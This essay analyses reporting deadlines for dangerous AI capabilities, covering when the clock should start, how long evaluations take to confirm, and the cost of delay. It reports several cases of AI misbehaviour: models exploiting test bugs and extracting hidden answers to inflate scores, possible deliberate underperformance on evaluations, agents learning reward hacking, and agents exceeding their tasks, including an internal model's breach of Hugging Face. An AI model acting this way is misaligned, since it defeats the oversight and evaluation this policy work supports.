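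Aviation and nuclear regulators also know much more about what can fail than AI regulators do. They wrote their lists after decades of accidents and near misses, and a listed event usually has an obvious start. AI regulators have a shorter history to draw on, so they have a greater need for a broad category for unanticipated capabilities. The NRC's category for unanalysed conditions is a useful model, because it covers situations that the plant's safety analysis did not consider. An AI law could similarly require a report when a model shows a serious capability that the developer's latest risk assessment did not cover. The NRC needed extra guidance to make its category workable, so an AI regulator would probably need to publish examples from the start.

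Fixed reporting deadlines can apply even to new technology. The NRC's new framework for licensing commercial reactors, Part 53, keeps the one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines, according to the eCFR, although some designs that could use the framework have little or no operating history.

The European schedule is easier to copy than the American manufacturers' rule because it does not let a company put off the first deadline until its investigation is finished. Its later deadlines would need more care. An airline can often establish why a part cracked within three months, but a developer may confirm within weeks that a model can automate some AI research and still not know how the model acquired the ability. Developers should therefore be able to file a final report that settles whether the finding was real but not what caused it.

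## When does the clock start?

A reactor shuts down at a recorded time, but an AI model becomes able to break into a well-protected network gradually, during training. Its developer can see that progress only by testing checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way. If a checkpoint from 1 February fails a test and one from 1 March passes, the model probably gained the ability in February, but nobody knew at the time.

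A test result also depends on elicitation. A checkpoint that fails in March may pass in May because someone gave it better tools, in which case the ability existed two months before the developer had anything to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for this by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do. Staff may also notice an ability before anyone tests for it. Anthropic's employees made early claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions while using the model in their own work.

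Some thresholds have a delay built in. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the highest level for AI self-improvement in two ways. It can be equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or it can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm the second condition, the model would have had the ability for months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts an expected doubling of the pace of AI progress as well as an observed one. Anthropic could therefore conclude sooner that its threshold had been met, but the date would depend on a forecast.

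A law can't start the clock from the ability itself, so it has to use something that the developer learns or decides.

### Five possible starts

| Start | Who controls the date | How a developer could postpone it |
|---|---|---|
| First striking result | The staff who run the tests | Test later or less thoroughly, or call the result unremarkable |
| Reasonable belief | The staff and managers who assess the result, though a regulator can review their judgement | Keep raising doubts, or keep the result from the people who would have to draw a conclusion |
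| Confirmed result | Whoever decides how much checking is enough | Order another rerun or a harder test |
| Formal determination | Senior executives | Put off the meeting, or ask for more evidence |
| Date on which the developer should have known | A regulator or court, looking back | Keep poor records, which make an earlier date harder to prove |

The first striking result is easy to date, because the computer that runs a test records the time, but it is harder to decide which results are striking. A developer that runs hundreds of tests will get some odd scores, and a law that started the clock at each one would produce many false alarms. Legislators could avoid this by naming tests and pass marks in advance, but only for dangers they had foreseen.

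The AI Incident Reporting Act starts the clock at reasonable belief, which gives staff time to rule out an obvious fault. Sensible people might still disagree by several days about when a belief became reasonable. But a regulator can compare the date the developer gives with its test records and internal messages, which often show what staff thought at the time.

A confirmed result would be more reliable, but testers can always run a model again, so confirmation has no natural end. A formal determination leaves the clearest record, usually the minutes of a meeting, but the company chooses when to meet. The SEC's rule on cyberattacks has the same weakness and tries to limit it by banning unreasonable delay in making that decision.

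The date on which a developer should have known about an ability could be the date the information should have reached the right people in the company, or the date proper testing would have revealed the ability. The Irish regulator used the first meaning in the Twitter case, where staff in one part of the company already had the information. The second goes further and would require the law to define proper testing. Neither works well alone, because a developer can't calculate its deadline from a date that someone else will choose a year later, but either could still catch a company that had put off finding out.

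### The same finding under different clocks

Suppose a developer gets a striking result on a cyberattack test at 18:00 on Thursday 4 March 2027. A rerun produces a similar result on Friday 12 March, and a company committee declares on Monday 22 March that the threshold has been crossed. The table shows when the report would be due.

| Clock starts | 72 hours | 4 business days | 7 days | 15 days |
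|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result, 4 March | Sunday 7 March | Wednesday 10 March | Thursday 11 March | Friday 19 March |
| Rerun, 12 March | Monday 15 March | Thursday 18 March | Friday 19 March | Saturday 27 March |
| Declaration, 22 March | Thursday 25 March | Friday 26 March | Monday 29 March | Tuesday 6 April |

The deadline depends more on when the clock starts than on how long the window is. Lengthening the window from 72 hours to 15 days gives the developer 12 more days, but starting the clock at the declaration instead of the first result gives it 18 more days.

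A 72-hour or seven-day clock starting at the first result would end before the rerun, so the developer would have to report based on one test. The 72-hour window would also include only one full working day. With 15 days, the developer would have had the rerun result for a week, but would still have to report before its committee had decided.

Reasonable belief would begin between the dates in the first two rows. If testers spent Friday and Monday reading the records of the first test and found no sign that the model had cheated, they could reasonably believe the result by Monday 8 March. A seven-day report would then be due on 15 March. The company's lawyers might argue that belief became reasonable only with the rerun, which would move the deadline to 19 March. They would struggle to argue for a later date, because few people would doubt a result that had come up twice. A clock that starts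 with the declaration has no such limit, because the committee could just as easily meet on 22 April.

Suppose an engineer had seen the model carry out a similar attack on Monday 22 February and mentioned it in a chat message that nobody followed up. A regulator might decide that the company should have known that day. A seven-day deadline would then have passed on 1 March, three days before the result the company regards as its first.

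### How companies declare a threshold crossed

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations under the Preparedness Framework. Company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees its decisions. Automated tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI also considers expert testing and outside evaluations before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

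OpenAI did so in August 2026 with a model called Astra. The threshold was "Critical" cyber capability, the highest of OpenAI's levels. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had run tests "over the past few days" and had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level.

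OpenAI therefore told the public within a day of its decision. The start date is slightly uncertain, because the post puts the conclusion on 6 August but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates it to 7 August. A day made no difference to OpenAI, but it would be a third of a 72-hour window. Neither post gives the date of the first striking result.

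The firmer finding came on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model had reached the Critical level. In the meantime, its staff had built a new test in case Astra had seen material from an older one during training, and experts had found that the model could break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

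If a law had given OpenAI four business days from 1 September, its report would have been due on 8 September, after the Labor Day weekend and five days after the release. A seven-day deadline counted from 6 August would have fallen on 13 August, three weeks before the release. The case is good evidence that a developer can report a serious cyber finding long before confirming it. It is weaker evidence about developers in general, because OpenAI chose to publish, and announcing a very powerful model may have helped it commercially.

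Being unable to rule out an ability is also a lower standard than reasonably believing that a model has it. A law that required reasonable belief might not have covered OpenAI's conclusion of 6 August. A law that covered every ability a developer could not rule out would capture more real milestones, but it could also lead to many vague reports, because a developer that tests badly can rule out very little.

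A law could instead start the clock no later than the day a developer begins treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI, for example, monitored the model Astra more closely and paused work with it that did not meet the company's stricter security rules. Steps like these leave dated records that are hard to dispute. But a developer might put off safeguards to avoid starting the clock, which would be worse than a late report. This rule would therefore suit a short report with few consequences for the company, not one that automatically led to an investigation.

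#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses internally could pose much greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on its risk assessments. The 30-day rule covers risks from automated research and from models acting against their developer's wishes. A new cyber ability would not trigger it unless it added to one of those risks.

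The 30 days start only with the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. If the committee in the March example worked under this rule, the company would have until 21 April to publish, 48 days after the first result. The AI research threshold also depends on a determination, because under the policy it is met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds.

In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

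METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) concluded in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. This does not show that the model had crossed the threshold. But a company that relies on a staff survey can choose when the clock starts by choosing when to send the survey out.

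Anthropic partly avoided this problem by promising to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Staff can usually compare two models sooner than they can decide whether a model could replace a research department. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, also did not require proof that a model had crossed a threshold. It let the company use its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

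#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with expert help where needed. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of "tracked" levels for some significant but less severe risks.

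Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

The company aims to tell governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This commitment does not apply if the company believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk. Boeing made a similar judgement about the missing alert on the 737 MAX.

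### Are company thresholds too coarse for a legal duty?

Critics can object that the companies' own thresholds are too vague and differ too much to support a legal duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only the companies' written commitments, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

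A law that relied on companies' own thresholds would leave some companies with nothing to report. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found thresholds in nine of 12 published policies. The exceptions were those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

The gaps between levels can also be large. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", is fully automated AI research. A model could double or triple the speed of OpenAI's research without reaching Critical, and the company would have no new threshold to report.

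A legal duty could make matters worse by giving companies a reason to raise their thresholds or make them vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear explanation. These are good reasons not to let each company define its own reporting duty, but they do not rule out using thresholds.

#### Reporting below the danger line

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed that developers report a capability well before it becomes unacceptably dangerous, with a "significant buffer" between the abilities that staff must report and those that would pause development. The proposal was for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, in which technical staff would report capabilities to the project's leaders. A false alarm would be less of a problem there than in a private company, which might worry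 about lawsuits, investors and competitors. The idea still applies to private companies, because reporting is a much smaller burden than pausing.

A lower threshold would also make it clearer when the clock starts. In early August, OpenAI did not know whether Astra had reached the Critical level, but its tests already pointed to a significant advance in cyber ability. If the law had required a report the first time a model broke into an up-to-date browser without step-by-step help, OpenAI could have reported a definite result as soon as it had one and decided later whether Astra had reached the Critical level.

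Developers already accept some of this reasoning. Anthropic's policy says of its AI research threshold that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible", though it is referring to thresholds for lighter safeguards rather than for reports. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds could serve as reporting thresholds with little change. But the company may raise an alert threshold if it decides that a model is still far from the critical level, so a law would have to require a report when a model first crosses the threshold, before the company could raise it.

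For AI research, a threshold based on use may work better than one based on ability. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any model the company uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A company knows when it assigns a model to such work, because someone has to approve the computing power. A law would still have to define "large-scale", but it could use a number, and nobody would have to decide whether the model could replace every researcher.

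Lower thresholds would lead to more reports and go out of date faster, so the regulator would have to raise them regularly or require each developer to file a full report only for its first model to cross a threshold.

### Does a deadline reward late testing?

If the clock starts with a test result, a developer can delay its deadline by testing late, testing less often or putting little work into eliciting the model's capabilities. There is no public evidence that a company has done this to avoid a reporting deadline, but few such deadlines exist yet.

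Developers also have good reasons to test early. They want to know what they have built, and they may need to protect it from theft. Under their own policies, a finding can require much more of them than a report. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. That policy would have given a company a stronger reason to ignore a model's abilities than having to write a two-page report. The temptation to avoid a report this way is probably greatest when a developer expects that a finding would require a report but no change to its plans.

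Existing assessment schedules leave some room for delay. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It also runs a lighter check after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior and often adds to its abilities. These checks compare the new version with one the company has already assessed, and may rely on general benchmark scores. If the company never released a model, this schedule would not require a full assessment of it.

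A law could instead require tests on a fixed schedule. The main difficulty is that deadlines can lead to rushed testing. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company admitted finishing one round three days late. Staff had used the extra time to improve their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, which the company believed had produced better results. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That was a large change for a three-day overrun, and a short grace period would have solved the same problem without doubling the time an ability could go untested.

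The same review found that some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step. The company thought this probably hadn't caused it to seriously underestimate the model's abilities. But a developer can run every test on time and still learn too little, so a schedule would also need minimum standards for elicitation.

The reporting schedule should depend on training progress as well as the calendar, because a model can change a great deal in a month or hardly at all in six. Hastings-Woodhouse combined quarterly reports with a report after each set increase in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Company frameworks provided precedents for the size of that increase. OpenAI used a doubling, Anthropic a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold one. A law could also require quick automated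 tests after each major post-training run and before wide internal use, and slower expert studies less often.

A schedule would make the "should have known" standard much easier to apply. Suppose the law required a cyber test by 1 March and the developer ran it on 4 April. The regulator could start the clock on 1 March, when the developer would have had the result if it had obeyed the law, so testing late would no longer give it more time to report.

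Scheduled tests would still miss abilities that nobody had thought to test for and abilities that the tests could no longer measure, as with Anthropic's Model 2. The first evidence of these may be an employee's surprise at what a model has just done. Requiring staff to report such observations, as European aviation does within 72 hours, would at least record the date of the observation, even if the company took longer to decide what it meant.

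## How long does it take to confirm an evaluation result?

A developer can rerun many automated tests within a day or two, but a trial of whether a model helps novices make a dangerous virus can take months. The time needed depends on what the developer claims the model can do and which mistakes the developer has to rule out first.

### What can make a first result wrong

The quickest check is to run the same test again. This shows whether the model was lucky, but it would repeat most other errors.

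| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | Would repeating the same test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks | Too high or too low | Partly, but the choice of tasks stays the same |
| Leaked answers | Too high | No |
| Grading faults | Too high or too low | No |
| The model exploits the scoring | Too high | Only if someone reads the records |
| Setup errors | Too high or too low | No |
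| Weak elicitation | Too low | No |
| The model underperforms | Too low | Rarely |

A model's training text can include the answers to a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, but OpenAI warned that earlier exposure to the flaws in the test might have inflated the score, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model scored 39.0% on a version that used only flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Leaked answers may not explain the whole difference, since the newer flaws could have been harder. OpenAI also had better evidence of the model's skill, because Astra had found unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, which could not have been in its training text.

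A model can also get a high score by cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the problem, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts:

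- about 11 hours if it counted them as failures, its usual practice;
- about 71 hours if it discarded them, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol could not fully automate AI research. A developer can sometimes rule out a milestone without a reliable score, but this becomes harder as models approach the threshold.

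Faults in grading can raise or lower a score. An automated grader may accept work that an expert would reject. In February, METR (2026) reported that software maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a common programming test. Broken tasks can also hide an ability. If 2% of a test's tasks are broken, a perfect model scores only 98% and would miss a milestone that required 99%. METR (2026) gave this as one reason it is so hard to measure very high reliability.

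A test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities makes the model look safer than it is. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how Booz Allen, a consulting firm, ranked models by their skill at cyberattacks, but the ranking disappeared when the models used attack software. The apparent differences between the models therefore depended heavily on their tools. A developer that tests a model with poor tools may have no striking result to confirm.

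Finally, a model that recognises a test might fail it on purpose. METR used AI to check the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to have underperformed on purpose, but this kind of check works only if the model writes down what it is doing. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The drop could mean that Sol was worse at recognising tests, but it is not very reassuring because METR found that Sol often reasoned about its test environment.

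### A setup error in the UK's hardest cyber test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest test of this kind, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

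The models were meant to start outside the network and first break into its outward-facing computers. But AISI had misconfigured a router, so a model could skip that step by faking connections that seemed to come from inside the network. AISI disclosed the error in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Zorz (2026) quoted the passage in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

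All 23 successes came from a network with this fault. Another 23 runs would not have revealed it, because finding it required examining how the models got in. The fault weakens the evidence that the models could have broken in from outside, but they still had to defeat the internal defences to reach their goal. If Sol had the same shortcut, as seems likely, the comparison between the models is also still valid.

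AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and nobody defended the network during the attack. Confirming the result therefore shows only that the models could take over this network under these conditions. A claim about real companies would need different evidence, since most of them use cloud services and Zero Energy had none.

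### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 50% on a certain kind of task, and a model solves 58 out of 100. The tasks are a sample of those the developer could have used, so another 100 would probably give a different score. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 10 percentage points.

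If a model scores 58% on an evaluation with a 50% threshold, and the margin of error is ten points, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 68%. The model has probably crossed the threshold, but the developer can't be confident of this. Halving the margin to five points requires roughly four times as many tasks, or about 375. If the model's true score is 58%, the developer would need about 300 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above 50%.

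Running the same 100 tasks again would reduce the effect of luck on each task, but it would not show whether those tasks were unusually easy. To find that out, the developer needs new tasks, and good ones take a long time to make. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy.

The number of tasks near the threshold matters more than the total number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objected to people drawing large conclusions about AI progress from only 14 tasks. With 14 tasks and a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points either way.

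METR's test also has too few long tasks for the newest models. It had about 230 tasks in March, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

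The choice of statistical method can also affect whether a model appears to have crossed a threshold. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of success, and other reasonable curves lower the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. If a law set a milestone at 10 hours, the same test results could put a model at 12 hours on one curve and about eight on another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A law that used time horizons would have to specify the curve as well as the number of hours.

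Small samples are less of a problem when the question is whether a model can do something at all. In the spring, one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The difference is weak evidence that the newer version was better, because one at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two were equally good. But three genuine successes are ample evidence that the older version could complete the attack. A milestone defined as "has done this at least once" is therefore much quicker to confirm than one defined by a success rate.

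### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Even a good test produces many false alarms if few of the models it tests have crossed the threshold. Suppose 20% of tested models have crossed it, and the test flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 15% of the rest. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models.

| | Models that have crossed | Models that have not | Chance that a model in this row has crossed |
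|---|---|---|---|
| All tested models | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Flagged by one test | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| Flagged by a second, independent test too | 162 | 18 | 90% |

A first alarm is right 60% of the time. A second, equally accurate test raises the chance that the model has reached the milestone to 90% if it also gives an alarm, and lowers it to 15% if it finds nothing. A 15% chance is still too high for the developer to treat the first alarm as disproved, especially if the milestone concerns a biological weapon.

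These figures also depend on how common the ability is. A first alarm would be right 24% of the time if 5% of tested models had crossed the threshold, and 86% of the time if half had. An alarm is more credible for a company's strongest new model than for a small model, because the stronger model was more likely to have crossed the threshold in the first place.

#### Why two tests are seldom independent

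The 90% figure assumes that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If half of the 120 false alarms came from a fault that both tests share, such as leaked answers, all 60 of those would recur, along with nine of the others. The two tests would then agree on 69 false alarms and the 162 real ones, so a double alarm would be right only 70% of the time.

Two tests can share many faults. They may use the same public tasks or run the model with the same tools, and the model has the same habits in both. A model that has learned to look for hidden answers may do so in any test where it can.

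Tests can also rely on the same human data. METR estimates each task's difficulty from how long people took to complete it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Anyone who tested a model against the same timings would get the same error, however many times they ran the test.

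A test by a different organisation, using its own tasks, is closer to an independent check. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, though neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. AISI later found a large difference between the same models in its simulated network. A faulty router in London could not have affected Irregular's results, so the two findings together are much stronger evidence than a second set of runs on Zero Energy would have been.

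### How long do the checks take?

#### Automated runs

Running an existing test can take less than a week. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy 12 times from 10 to 13 November 2026. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. Twelve consecutive runs of that length would take more than a week, so AISI evidently ran several at once. At the median cost, all 12 would total about $2,000.

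AISI published the results on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended. It also had to write two public accounts in that time, so the interval doesn't show how long AISI needed to confirm the finding. But a result isn't confirmed as soon as the last run ends, because someone still has to read the records and work out whether an error such as the faulty router changes the conclusion.

#### Expert review

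*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the AI developers' industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives typical times for two kinds of assessment. A comparison with earlier models uses mostly automated tests and takes days. If a model is approaching a threshold, staff may test whether it can overcome the obstacles that would stop an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill. This involves experts as well as automated tests and takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need more investigation.

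These times are the industry's own account of how long planned assessments normally take, and they don't cover emergencies. They are counted from when the testers receive the model, so a company that has to find a virologist and arrange secure access after a surprising result will need longer than one that already has both.

OpenAI took longer to assess the Astra model. It announced its firmer finding 26 days after concluding that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and spent part of that time building a new test. It may have reached the finding before announcing it, so 26 days is an upper limit on how long it needed.

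#### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can catch errors that a company's own staff have stopped noticing, but it first needs access to the model, and it may have other commitments or problems of its own. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened its security. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume that week.

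The pause was therefore still in force when OpenAI announced its firmer finding about Astra on 1 September. If a law had required AISI to confirm the finding with its most dangerous tests, OpenAI would have waited at least another month. A confirmation rule should allow more than one evaluator, or let the developer proceed without one if none is available.

Contracts can also slow the publication of a result. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information.

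Outside evaluators can check findings about a model before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report and received private information about how the companies used them. But a broad study of four companies is a poor guide to how quickly an evaluator could check one alarming result.

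#### Trials with people

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare their results. In studies of biological weapons risk, participants work on safer tasks that require similar skills. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" but doesn't say how long they typically take.

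Trials that test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work are slow because they need many participants and laboratory space is limited. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a task without the model, and a developer wants to detect a rise to 40% with it. A trial with the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size) needs about 80 people in each group. If each person needs two weeks in a laboratory with room for 20, the 160 participants will take 16 weeks. A laboratory four times the size would cut this to four weeks, but the developer would still have to recruit and screen the participants and analyse the results.

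Even then, the trial may overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. It may also understate the danger if the participants are less determined than an attacker or too few to reveal a small effect.

The Forum suggests running these trials periodically to judge the overall risk, then applying the findings to comparable models. Comparing a new model with one that has already gone through a trial might take days. This is quicker than running a new trial but less certain, particularly if the new model is far more capable than the earlier one. It may also be the only practical choice if companies release new models every few months.

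### What AI agents can speed up

AI has made some of the work of confirming a result much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable of the two Astra models, was also quicker to test. Its median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can repeat a test sooner when the model takes less time to reach its goal.

AI can also read the records, which matters more because many errors show up only there. METR's AI review of GPT-5's reasoning checked for underperformance and also found many cases of cheating. People would need far longer to read thousands of pages of reasoning. Agents can help with the statistics too. AI wrote nearly all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data.

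A reviewing model may share blind spots with the model it reviews, especially if the same company trained both. Even after finding a suspicious attempt, evaluators still have to decide how to count it. METR identified Sol's cheating, but its estimates still ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

AI agents do little to shorten the steps that depend on people's time. If a law defines a milestone by comparison with human experts, someone has to find out how long the experts take. Timing a person on a month-long project takes at least a month. METR has no tasks that long, and Cotra notes that the human times for its longer tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

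Developers can do some of this work in advance. They can time experts on difficult tasks and set aside unused tasks for checking surprising results. They could even run a trial's control group early, so that only the group using the model would remain to be tested when a new model arrived. That would save weeks, but the comparison would be less reliable because the two groups would no longer come from the same pool at the same time. The later group might be more skilled or have better tools apart from the model.

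### Which milestones are quick to confirm?

The table gives rough estimates, based on the evidence above, of how long it takes to confirm different milestones. The estimates are for a developer that has already built the first test and can find the people it needs.

| Time | Milestone | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | The model breaks into an up-to-date browser | Another team runs the attack on a clean computer |
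| Days | The model takes over a simulated network that defeated earlier models | Repeated runs, and a search of the records for cheating and setup errors |
| Weeks | The model meets a broad threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks | New tests, expert review and perhaps an outside evaluator |
| Months | The model helps novices with the skills needed for a biological weapon | Recruiting people and giving them time to attempt the tasks |
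| Months | The model has doubled the speed of a company's AI research | Observing the company's progress for long enough to measure it |

An attack on a browser is quick to confirm because another team can run it on a clean computer that the model has never touched. If it works there, neither leaked answers nor a faulty grader can explain the success. The team only needs to check that the browser was up to date and that nobody had weakened its defences.

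Developers could confirm the biological milestone in weeks if a law required expert judgement instead of a trial. Experts could check whether the model gives correct advice at the steps where novices usually fail. This would leave more doubt about whether novices could follow the advice, but a developer could reach a reasonable conclusion without waiting for 160 people to finish a laboratory trial.

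Automated AI research is the hardest capability to confirm, because a model may do very well on tests and still be unable to replace staff. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's work differs from research at a frontier developer, but the result is a good reason to distrust a conclusion based only on test scores.

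Better tests may not arrive in time to help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Developers could instead measure the pace of their research, but progress varies from month to month, and new staff or more computing power could also explain a faster quarter. OpenAI's threshold requires the faster pace to last for several months, so running more tests at once can't shorten the wait.

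## What does a delay in reporting cost?

A developer can keep using a model while it checks what the model can do. Confirming that a model has automated AI research could take months, and in that time the company might give more staff access to the model, use it to build a successor, or start selling it. Someone might also steal the model, or a rival might reach the same ability. The harm from a late report depends on which of these happen and on whether anyone outside the company could have done something about them.

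### What can happen during the wait

A model can harm outsiders even if it never goes on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never intended to release that model. In a letter to the company, Casar (2026) wrote that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents (running copies of a model that can act on a computer) took part. The attack took only about four days, whereas Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

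Delay can also let a fault pass into later models. OpenAI found that during one training run, its agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so a company that misses the problem may build it into the next version. The model may also do part of the research for its successor, and once the company has trained that successor, a report on the original is out of date.

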